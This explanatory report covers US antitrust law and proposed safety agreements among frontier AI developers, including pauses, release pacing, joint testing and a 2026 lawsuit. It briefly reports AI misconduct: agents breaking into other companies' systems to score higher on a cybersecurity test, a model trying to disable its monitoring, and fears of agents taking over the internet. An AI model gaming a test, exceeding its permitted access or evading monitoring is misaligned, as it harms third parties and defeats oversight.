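# Antitrust relief for AI safety agreements and the objection that foreign firms would gain

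## What would rival AI firms agree on, and what is the objection from abroad?

Antitrust relief for AI safety agreements is a proposed change to United States law or enforcement policy that would let competing AI companies cooperate on safety with less risk of a lawsuit. The companies are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A safety agreement between them could cover testing, information sharing, danger levels, release timing or limits on development. Antitrust law exists to keep businesses competing, and it makes some of these agreements risky to sign and possibly illegal.

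The case for antitrust relief starts from concern about the speed of AI development. AI systems may help people launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and they may escape human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that commercial competition can make such risks worse and called on developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress. The main strategic objection is that developers elsewhere, above all in China, would not join such agreements and would benefit from the restraint of those that did.

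### From shared reports to a full pause

Possible agreements range from swapping information to stopping work altogether. Ordered by how much freedom to compete a signatory gives up, they run roughly like this:

- Sharing incident reports. Developers tell each other about safety failures and near misses. The nearest existing case is the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced in March 2025.
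- Testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models.
- Common safety thresholds. A safety threshold is a measured level of dangerous capability or misbehaviour at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Signatories might all promise extra safeguards for any model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.
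- Release pacing. Signatories delay new models or limit how often they bring them out, for example by waiting 60 days after training ends.
- Limits on training or internal use. Signatories might agree not to set a new model to work on designing its successor until outside evaluators have examined it.
- A full pause. Several developers stop some kind of training or development until an agreed condition holds, such as proof that a known danger is under control.

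The biological-weapon threshold, the 60-day wait and the rule about successors are made-up examples, but the 2025 joint test was real. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the test covered only models already released to the public, and suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. If so, legal risk already limits even fairly light forms of cooperation, since testing is most useful before a model is released. The Forum's agreement offers little evidence yet because, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the public knows very little about how its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information.

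In practice, the heavier terms tend to come with the lighter ones. For example, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that developers pause only when a model fails. The developer of that model stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Such a scheme puts testing, incident reports, a threshold and a pause in one contract.

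An agreement also needs policing, since a developer could say it had stopped and carry on. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside examiners with the kind of access an employee has, much like the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. He distinguishes pacing from a pause. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm this.

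### Why one firm might not act alone

A company that thinks its models need more testing could test them for longer. Firms already take some steps of this kind without any agreement. Anthropic, for example, committed to embedded evaluators on its own. Acting alone becomes harder when a firm would lose its place in the market by being cautious.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses this difficulty as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. Suppose the first company to build a new kind of system earns the most. A developer that cuts safety work to go faster improves its own chance of coming first and lowers its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too.

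A game with two firms shows the mechanism. Askell and colleagues wrote the payoffs as letters, but the numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better result for the firm, counting profit and anything else it cares about. "Holds back" means taking the time that safety requires. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
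| **Firm A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by rushing. So A should rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Trusting B doesn't give A a reason to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Rushing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*. If the two firms sign a contract with a penalty of 2 for rushing while the other side keeps its word, A's reward for breaking the agreement falls from 4 to 2, and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is then better whenever 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is when A thinks B is more likely than not to comply. With the penalty in place, A's trust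 in B matters, and so does anything that lets A check what B is doing. This is the basic argument for an agreement with inspectors and penalties rather than good intentions.

The table simplifies the real industry. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit it may not, because latecomers can learn from a leader's research and avoid its mistakes. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because each can punish a rival's bad faith later. Drug companies race to market too, without a general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. Mengesha extends the same reasoning beyond the race to build models, arguing in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier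 AI Safety Policies* that firms underinvest in preparing for accidents because the benefits spread across everyone while the costs fall on a few.

The best-known attempt to persuade AI labs to pause was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, which asked all labs to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) blames the collective action problem, because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That is plausible, but the episode is weaker evidence for it than it looks, since a pause may have made little sense at the time anyway. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months, and that current models are very different.

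### Why competitors' agreements are suspect, and who can sue

A price war between two shops has the same structure as the table. Both would earn more if both kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, so both end up charging less than they would like. The difference is that the public benefits. Askell and colleagues use price wars to argue that some collective action problems between companies are good for everybody else, and that antitrust law is there to stop the companies from solving them.

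Antitrust rules therefore require a business to decide its prices and other competitive terms by itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, explains that buyers expect supply and demand to set the price, and that agreements to restrict competition often raise it. Limits on output cause the same concern. *Illegal Business Practices*, an older FTC guide, says that cutting the supply of a product drives up its price. An agreement among AI developers to hold back new models is, on its face, an agreement to cut supply, whatever its motive.

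The central statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement regardless of the parties' reasons (the per se rule) and weigh the good and bad effects of the rest (the rule of reason). Many dealings between rivals are harmless or useful, and the FTC mentions that they happen in settings such as trade associations, joint ventures and standard-setting bodies.

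The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases against a suspect agreement, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. A corporation convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison, though the FTC says prosecutors usually keep criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals can also sue, and according to the FTC they bring most antitrust suits.

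Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue over antitrust violations. The U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) entitles anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation to three times their losses (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. Antitrust cases are expensive to bring, and the FTC cites the Supreme Court's explanation that Congress wanted to encourage injured parties to act as "private attorneys general".

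A friendly administration in Washington therefore only partly protects an AI company, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs decide for themselves whether to sue. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) in California on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and a court order against the conduct.

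### Exemption, safe harbor and guidance

People who want legal room for safety agreements often use these three terms loosely, and the protection behind them differs a good deal.

An antitrust exemption is a statute that protects specified conduct from antitrust law, either entirely or by providing a defence in court. For example, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes.

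A safe harbor is a set of conditions under which conduct is presumptively lawful or carries smaller penalties, while the law still applies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies in a qualifying joint research venture can still be sued, but the court must apply the rule of reason, and a winning plaintiff recovers its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

In agency guidance, the Justice Department or the FTC states how it will treat certain conduct. Guidance can be general, like the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. It can also concern one plan, as in a "business review", where a company describes what it intends to do and the Justice Department responds with its view. Guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

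Guidance can contain a safe harbor, which is one reason the two are confused. The 2000 guidelines had one for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes in comments urging the agencies to restore it. It did not cover agreements that are illegal per se. Because it was a statement of enforcement policy, it protected participants only from action by the agencies.

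If five developers agree to wait 60 days before each release and a customer sues them, the outcome depends on the kind of antitrust relief they have. If an exemption covers the agreement, the customer loses. If a statutory safe harbor like the research act's covers it, the case goes ahead, but the customer has to show that the delay did more harm than good to competition and can recover only the actual loss. If the developers have only favourable guidance, the federal agencies will probably leave them alone, but the customer can still seek treble damages.

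### The objection from abroad and the domestic reply

The foreign free-rider objection is that an American agreement binds only those who sign it. Developers in other countries, above all China, would keep training and selling models while the signatories waited. They could take the signatories' customers, close the capability gap, or build the dangerous systems anyway with less care. Amodei rejects a general halt partly for this reason, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

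One reply to the objection about foreign firms is that the pressure to hurry comes mostly from other American companies. On this view, if Anthropic holds back a model, the customers it loses will mostly go to OpenAI or Google, and an American agreement can bind both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not want Amodei setting the pace but describes the present danger in similar terms, as a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Amodei maintains that coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

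## Which safety agreements does American antitrust law already allow?

Rival AI developers can probably share incident reports, test each other's models and write safety standards together without breaking American antitrust law. Agreeing to hold back models or stop training is much riskier, and a court might condemn such an agreement without asking why the companies made it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to all these agreements. A court first decides whether the companies made an agreement and, if they did, whether to judge it under the per se rule or the rule of reason. The companies can defend their agreement only under the rule of reason.

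### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that acts alone cannot break it. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that liability for price-fixing depends on proof of a "meeting of the minds" among competitors. A court can infer an agreement from emails, meetings and conduct, even if nobody signed anything, but similar behaviour alone isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than that regional telephone companies had behaved alike. Copying a rival is legal, so Google wouldn't break the law by delaying a model because it saw Anthropic delay one.

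Some promises are hard to classify as either a company's own decision or an agreement with a rival. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). Felstead argues that a promise merely to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the two companies might then have an agreement that limits supply. The charter's trigger is so vague that this may never happen.

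An agreement can also be illegal before anyone acts on it. According to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove the parties carried it out. Developers could in principle be held liable for a pause agreement even if no model ever failed a test.

### How a court chooses the test

Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements between competitors that fix prices, divide markets or limit output. The rule exists because such agreements harm competition so often that judges save time by presuming the harm. To pay for safety research, two AI developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Or they might divide the market, with one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, so that they don't duplicate work. Felstead expects courts to treat both agreements as illegal per se, whatever the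 developers intended.

Most other agreements get the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out its usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
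3. If the defendants succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

Under the rule of reason, customers who sue the five developers that agree to wait 60 days before each release have to show that the wait led to worse models or higher prices for them. The developers might answer that the extra testing made their models more reliable. The customers could reply that a shared testing standard would have made the models just as reliable without delaying any that had already passed. Under the per se rule, the customers only have to prove the agreement and their own losses, which makes the case much shorter.

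Courts sometimes take a "quick look", a shortened version of the rule of reason, at an agreement whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The defendants then have to justify the agreement almost at once.

A defendant may gain little by escaping the per se rule, as a case about college football shows. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs much of American college sport, had a plan that limited the number of games on television. No college could appear more than six times in two years or sell television rights outside the plan. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said it would ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but it used the rule of reason because colleges can't offer football at all without agreeing on some things, such as the number of players on a team.

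The NCAA still lost, because its plan had raised prices and reduced output and it could not meet the resulting "heavy burden" of justification. It argued that the limits protected ticket sales at stadiums, but the plan allowed broadcasts throughout the hours when colleges were playing. It also argued that the limits kept teams evenly matched, but the plan restricted only one source of income and did not limit colleges' spending. The Court added that a group can't excuse an open limit on price or output by saying that it lacks market power. An AI pause among a few smaller developers would therefore not be safe from antitrust liability just because of their size.

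### Reports, tests and standards

Lighter safety agreements, which don't require developers to sell less or charge more, should fare much better under antitrust law. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports, testing each other's models and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such work would survive the rule of reason.

Whether an agreement is allowed still depends partly on what the companies tell each other. A report that a model tried to disable its monitoring software helps other developers look for the same fault, but including the model's launch date and price would also help them plan their own launches. Regulators have also pursued information exchanges run by an outside firm. The American Action Forum points to a recent settlement between the Justice Department and Agri Stats, a data service for meat processors.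 Agri Stats had allegedly shared sensitive information that helped producers raise prices and cut output.

Joint testing raises this problem when the models are unreleased, since a tester may learn what a rival is about to sell. Separate testing teams, or an outside laboratory that reports only safety results, would reduce the risk. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says more generally that joint work by competing labs can benefit consumers if the labs have proper antitrust procedures. Developers that put a testing project into a contract may qualify for the rule of reason under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

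The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic stayed well within these limits. They covered only released models, so neither company had to reveal a future product, and neither promised to delay one.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have also worked together without an exemption, exchanging information and supporting outside research through a shared fund. Anthropic went further with Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. It kept the model from the public and, according to ProMarket, formed Project Glasswing with more than 40 companies that maintain critical internet infrastructure, including its competitors Google and Microsoft. CEI, a free-market think tank, reports that some antitrust experts warn the coalition risks violating section 1. But Anthropic restricted its own model unilaterally, and sharing it to repair software looks very different from agreeing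 to keep rival models off the market.

Agreements on standards carry more antitrust risk, because a standard can keep products off the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their supporters and voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court upheld their liability to a plastics manufacturer. But it also said private safety standards can help competition when they are based on expert judgement and set through procedures that keep out commercial bias. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes similar conditions, asking for favourable treatment of safety standards that stay open and non-discriminatory. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, says coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition.

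The way companies enforce a standard can also be illegal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that this could be illegal per se. An AI safety standard would carry a similar legal risk if Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell computing power, agreed not to sell it to developers that failed to meet the standard.

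A common safety threshold could pass as a standard if each developer could release a model as soon as it had the required safeguards. It would be harder to treat the threshold as a standard if one developer's failure obliged the others to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an accord of September 2026 whose signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Their commitments cover safety controls but not the speed of development, which is the subject with the most antitrust risk. The meetings may still raise antitrust concerns.

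### Four ways to arrange a pause

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead finds that the legal risk varies a good deal between the four versions of their plan.

Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment and stop only because of public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement, but it also does little to solve the collective action problem.

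In a shared-auditor arrangement, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor. The developer promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. The developers have no contract with each other, but one company's failure still suppresses another's output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests would give them a reasonable but far from certain argument for the rule of reason.

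The litigation over RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, shows why separate contracts may not be enough. According to *Operational Agency*, tenants alleged that landlords had handed their decisions on rent and supply to RealPage as a "common decision maker". Lawyers call this theory "hub-and-spoke", where the intermediary is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. In 2023 a court let the claims about ordinary apartments proceed and dismissed those about student housing. Unlike RealPage, a safety auditor would set no prices and need no confidential sales data. But each developer would know that its rivals had made matching promises, and a plaintiff would try to use that to prove a common plan.

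A formal pausing agreement is riskier still, because the developers promise each other directly that they will limit research, development and supply. A court could treat that as a plain output restriction and apply the per se rule. A law requiring the pause would be safest, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, but Congress would have to pass it.

A more reliable pause faces greater legal difficulty. Felstead observes that the features an effective pause needs also establish the existence and terms of an agreement.

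| Term | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer can rely on the others to stop | It is a promise between competitors to limit supply |
| Notice | Everyone stops when a danger appears | It records rivals telling each other when to stop |
| Verification | Nobody can secretly carry on | It shows that rivals monitored each other's work |
| Penalties | Breaking the promise no longer pays | It shows that the promise was binding |

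In the two-firm game described earlier, the penalty made holding back worthwhile, but a penalty could also create an antitrust problem. When the University of Pennsylvania announced in 1951 that it would televise all its home games, the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, and the four colleges due to play there refused to come. Pennsylvania gave in. Thirty years later, a group of colleges made a separate deal with the broadcaster NBC, and the NCAA again threatened discipline. The trial court objected to the NCAA's price fixing and its limit on televised games, and it also treated the threat of discipline as a threatened boycott of potential competitors. A safety pact that punished developers for leaving could face a similar claim.

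Release pacing has much the same weakness as a pause, even when it serves the government's aims. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers a recent executive order that asks for a voluntary 30-day government review before new frontier models are released. A company might be willing to give officials more time, but only if its competitors did too. An agreement among them to allow 90 days would also be an agreement to delay their products.

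Limits on training are harder to classify, because a half-trained model isn't yet for sale. A plaintiff would say that less training means fewer or worse products later. The developers could answer that judges have little experience with such agreements. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule for that reason. A promise not to use a model to design its successor until outsiders have examined the model would probably be easier to defend than a halt to all training, because it restricts only one use of the model and lets work resume after the examination.

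### Can safety justify the agreement?

Developers whose agreement was judged under the rule of reason would want to argue that it prevented a disaster. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from submitting competitive bids, and the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that competition improves safety and quality as well as price, because buyers can choose among offers, and that only Congress can make an exception for an industry.

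The Court applied the same reasoning to quality of care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment patients needed. The Court judged the agreement under the rule of reason and still ruled against them. It found little evidence that patients would suffer, and it rejected the argument that customers should have less information because they might make bad choices with it.

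AI developers would have better evidence than the dentists had if a model had just failed a test of whether it would help build biological weapons. But that may not be enough. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert also doubts that antitrust agencies know enough to weigh them, and worries that companies would soon use other social goals as excuses too.

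Still, the engineers' ban was unusually broad, covering simple and complicated projects alike. An AI pause could be limited to models that had failed a particular test and could end when the problem was fixed. Developers could also keep competing on price and on every other product. These features would help them show that they had chosen the least restrictive means, but would help less if the court saw the pause itself as an attack on competition.

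The product standards cases offer a more promising defence. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court accepted that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products, but that such standards can still help competition. A footnote in the engineers' opinion also cited with approval *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which an appeals court let a hair-products company restrict sales of its professional products partly for safety reasons. That restriction bound a distributor, not a competitor, so the case is only a partial precedent. Developers could argue that a shared test helps buyers compare models and trust the ones that pass. This argument suits a release standard better than a general pause, because a pause gives buyers nothing new to compare.

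The companies could also argue that safe AI cannot be offered at all without the pause, much as football cannot be played without common rules. But companies already sell AI models without such an agreement, and a court would ask why customers could not keep buying them.

Felstead sees some merit in a different reply, that the harm from frontier AI is different in kind because it could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies involved. This challenges a central part of the Court's reasoning, since a buyer's freedom to choose a safer product does not protect a stranger from someone else's purchase. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, because a collapsing bridge kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people, and a judge might find that decisive, but the difference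 is mainly one of scale. No precedent supports the argument, so a company would take a large risk by relying on it.

### Is the barrier the law or the lawyers?

Many antitrust specialists think that firms have more freedom than they use. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, takes this position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. This is weaker support for a pause than it may seem, because one of them opposed an exemption out of a preference for regulation, and another warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

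A company's lawyer might reasonably refuse to approve an agreement that is probably legal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer gives customers a 2 percent chance of winning a case over joint testing and puts their losses at $500 million. Treble damages would be $1.5 billion, so the expected cost is $30 million, excluding the company's own legal fees. The company would bear the whole risk, while most of the safety benefit would go to the public. The lawsuit filed in September 2026 has probably made company lawyers more nervous because, as Stan reported, the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

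Just Security reports signs that this caution already has effects. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Formal requests for the agencies' views can take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous fault. People who helped develop a bill to protect this kind of work wrote the article, which acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies apart. The limits of the 2025 joint tests may also have causes other than antitrust caution, because OpenAI and Anthropic had obvious commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

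Distillation provides better evidence, because the companies' interests agree on it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American developers accuse Chinese companies of using it to copy their models. All the American developers would gain from stopping it. Yet Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from legal protection. But rivalry can't easily explain why companies would pass up a joint defence of their own products, so fear of antitrust law probably holds back some useful cooperation.

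Guidance or a narrow safe harbor could therefore make a real difference to testing and information sharing, where the law already seems fairly favourable. It could do less for release pacing or a pause, because there the lawyers are worried about the law itself. Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause even if the companies find a way to verify it.

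## Can firms slow down together without a formal agreement?

AI developers can lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides independently. The law is less clear when they have first publicly told each other that everyone should slow down. The heads of four leading developers did this in September 2026, and customers sued their companies within a week.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

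In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development. In July, senior staff at several developers signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

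Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
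3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei admitted that parts of the second step would be legally difficult. He wanted the American government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The request for a waiver covering conversations is much narrower than the plan. It might let the companies discuss how fast is too fast, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a promise to delay a model. It would also have no force in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and its only informal safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

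Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

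### The lawsuit

The lawsuit of 18 September, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is before the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies have agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

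As Stan reports, the plaintiffs describe an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as the acceptance and Lehane's statement as the confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's waiver request shows the companies understood the plan as coordination, and that OpenAI's refusal to wait shows intent.

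According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs may struggle to get treble damages because they sued six days after the essay appeared, and slower progress could hardly have harmed subscribers by then. They also want an injunction, which is more realistic because a plaintiff can seek one against a threatened loss.

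### When does a public exchange become an agreement?

The AI companies' most obvious defence is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 case in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The customers quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court still rejected the complaint, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. It held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone doesn't do so.

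A judge applies this test before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over internal documents. The timing matters because nobody outside the companies knows what they discussed during the weeks of talks that Lehane mentioned, and discovery would let the plaintiffs find out.

The *Buist* plaintiffs can answer that they don't need to infer an agreement from similar behaviour, because the companies announced one. But it is unclear what the companies agreed to do. Altman matched one commitment, to admit outside evaluators, but that doesn't reduce supply. He and Musk endorsed a goal for the pace of development without naming a model, a date or a length of delay. Amodei described coordination as still to come and as needing the government's help. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption is also ambiguous. He was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence", much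 of which could be lawful, and the same reply welcomed consistent federal safety requirements.

An older case helps the plaintiffs more. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all. The operator asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for their films and stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had agreed with each other. It was enough that they took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

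Amodei's essay could count as such an invitation. The plaintiffs would find it harder to show that anyone took part, because the film distributors changed their terms, whereas the AI companies had mostly just posted messages. OpenAI paused training two days after the lawsuit, and Anthropic later delayed a model, so the plaintiffs could try to add those events to their case. But both companies had also paused training in the summer, before the essay, which suggests that each had its own reasons. The plaintiffs would reply that the coordination began in July.

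When the evidence is mainly parallel conduct, courts look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. If AI firms slowed down together, some of the usual factors would suggest an agreement and others would suggest independent decisions.

| Plus factor | For the plaintiffs | For the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against self-interest | Senior staff wrote that competition discouraged slowing down alone | OpenAI and Anthropic had safety failures of their own to fix |
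| Motive to conspire | A joint slowdown would protect each company's place in the market | Competitors in almost any industry could gain by restraining competition |
| Contact between rivals | Lehane confirmed weeks of talks | Companies may lawfully talk about safety |
| Sudden change | Four chiefs endorsed slowing down on one day | Three of them were answering a prominent essay |

The federal appeals court that covers California has been sceptical of such evidence. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), buyers alleged that guitar makers who attended the same trade meetings had agreed to adopt minimum advertised prices. The court upheld the dismissal, saying that a shared motive and a chance to conspire prove little, and that each maker could have been giving in separately to pressure from Guitar Center, the largest retailer. Judges in the Northern District of California must follow that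 decision.

Public statements can draw firms into a long antitrust lawsuit, as happened with airline baggage fees. In 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that his airline had not charged for a first checked bag mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not done so. He said AirTran would strongly consider a fee if Delta introduced one. Delta did so within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge allowed the case to proceed. The airlines won because the evidence didn't rule out independent decisions, but the case lasted until 2018.

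*Buist* could go the same way. Lehane's confirmation of private talks gives the plaintiffs a reasonable chance of reaching discovery, at least against the three companies he named. SpaceXAI has a stronger argument for dismissal, because the main public evidence against it is Musk's short post. To win, the plaintiffs would probably need internal documents showing that the companies had agreed on a slower pace.

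### Can a company invite its rivals to slow down?

If nobody accepts an invitation to collude, there is no agreement and no violation of section 1. But the FTC can still act against the invitation under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. On a call with investors, the head of Valassis had described the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled and promised not to do it again. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the FTC Act, so the *Buist* plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement.

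Amodei's essay differs from the Valassis call in purpose and audience. He argued for a public policy, asked for the government's involvement, and proposed no price or production target. Valassis gave details useful mainly to its competitor. If the FTC wanted to stop talk of a slowdown, it could still point out that Amodei asked competitors to limit how fast their products improve.

A conditional promise carries more antitrust risk than a general argument. Felstead, writing in Lawfare, quotes a leading AI company's statement that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This resembles AirTran's remark about baggage fees. Competitors can learn from it both the condition and the company's likely response, and they could meet the condition without contacting the company. A developer takes less risk if it announces a delay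 it has already decided on, gives its own reasons and doesn't make the length depend on what others do.

### Asking the government for help

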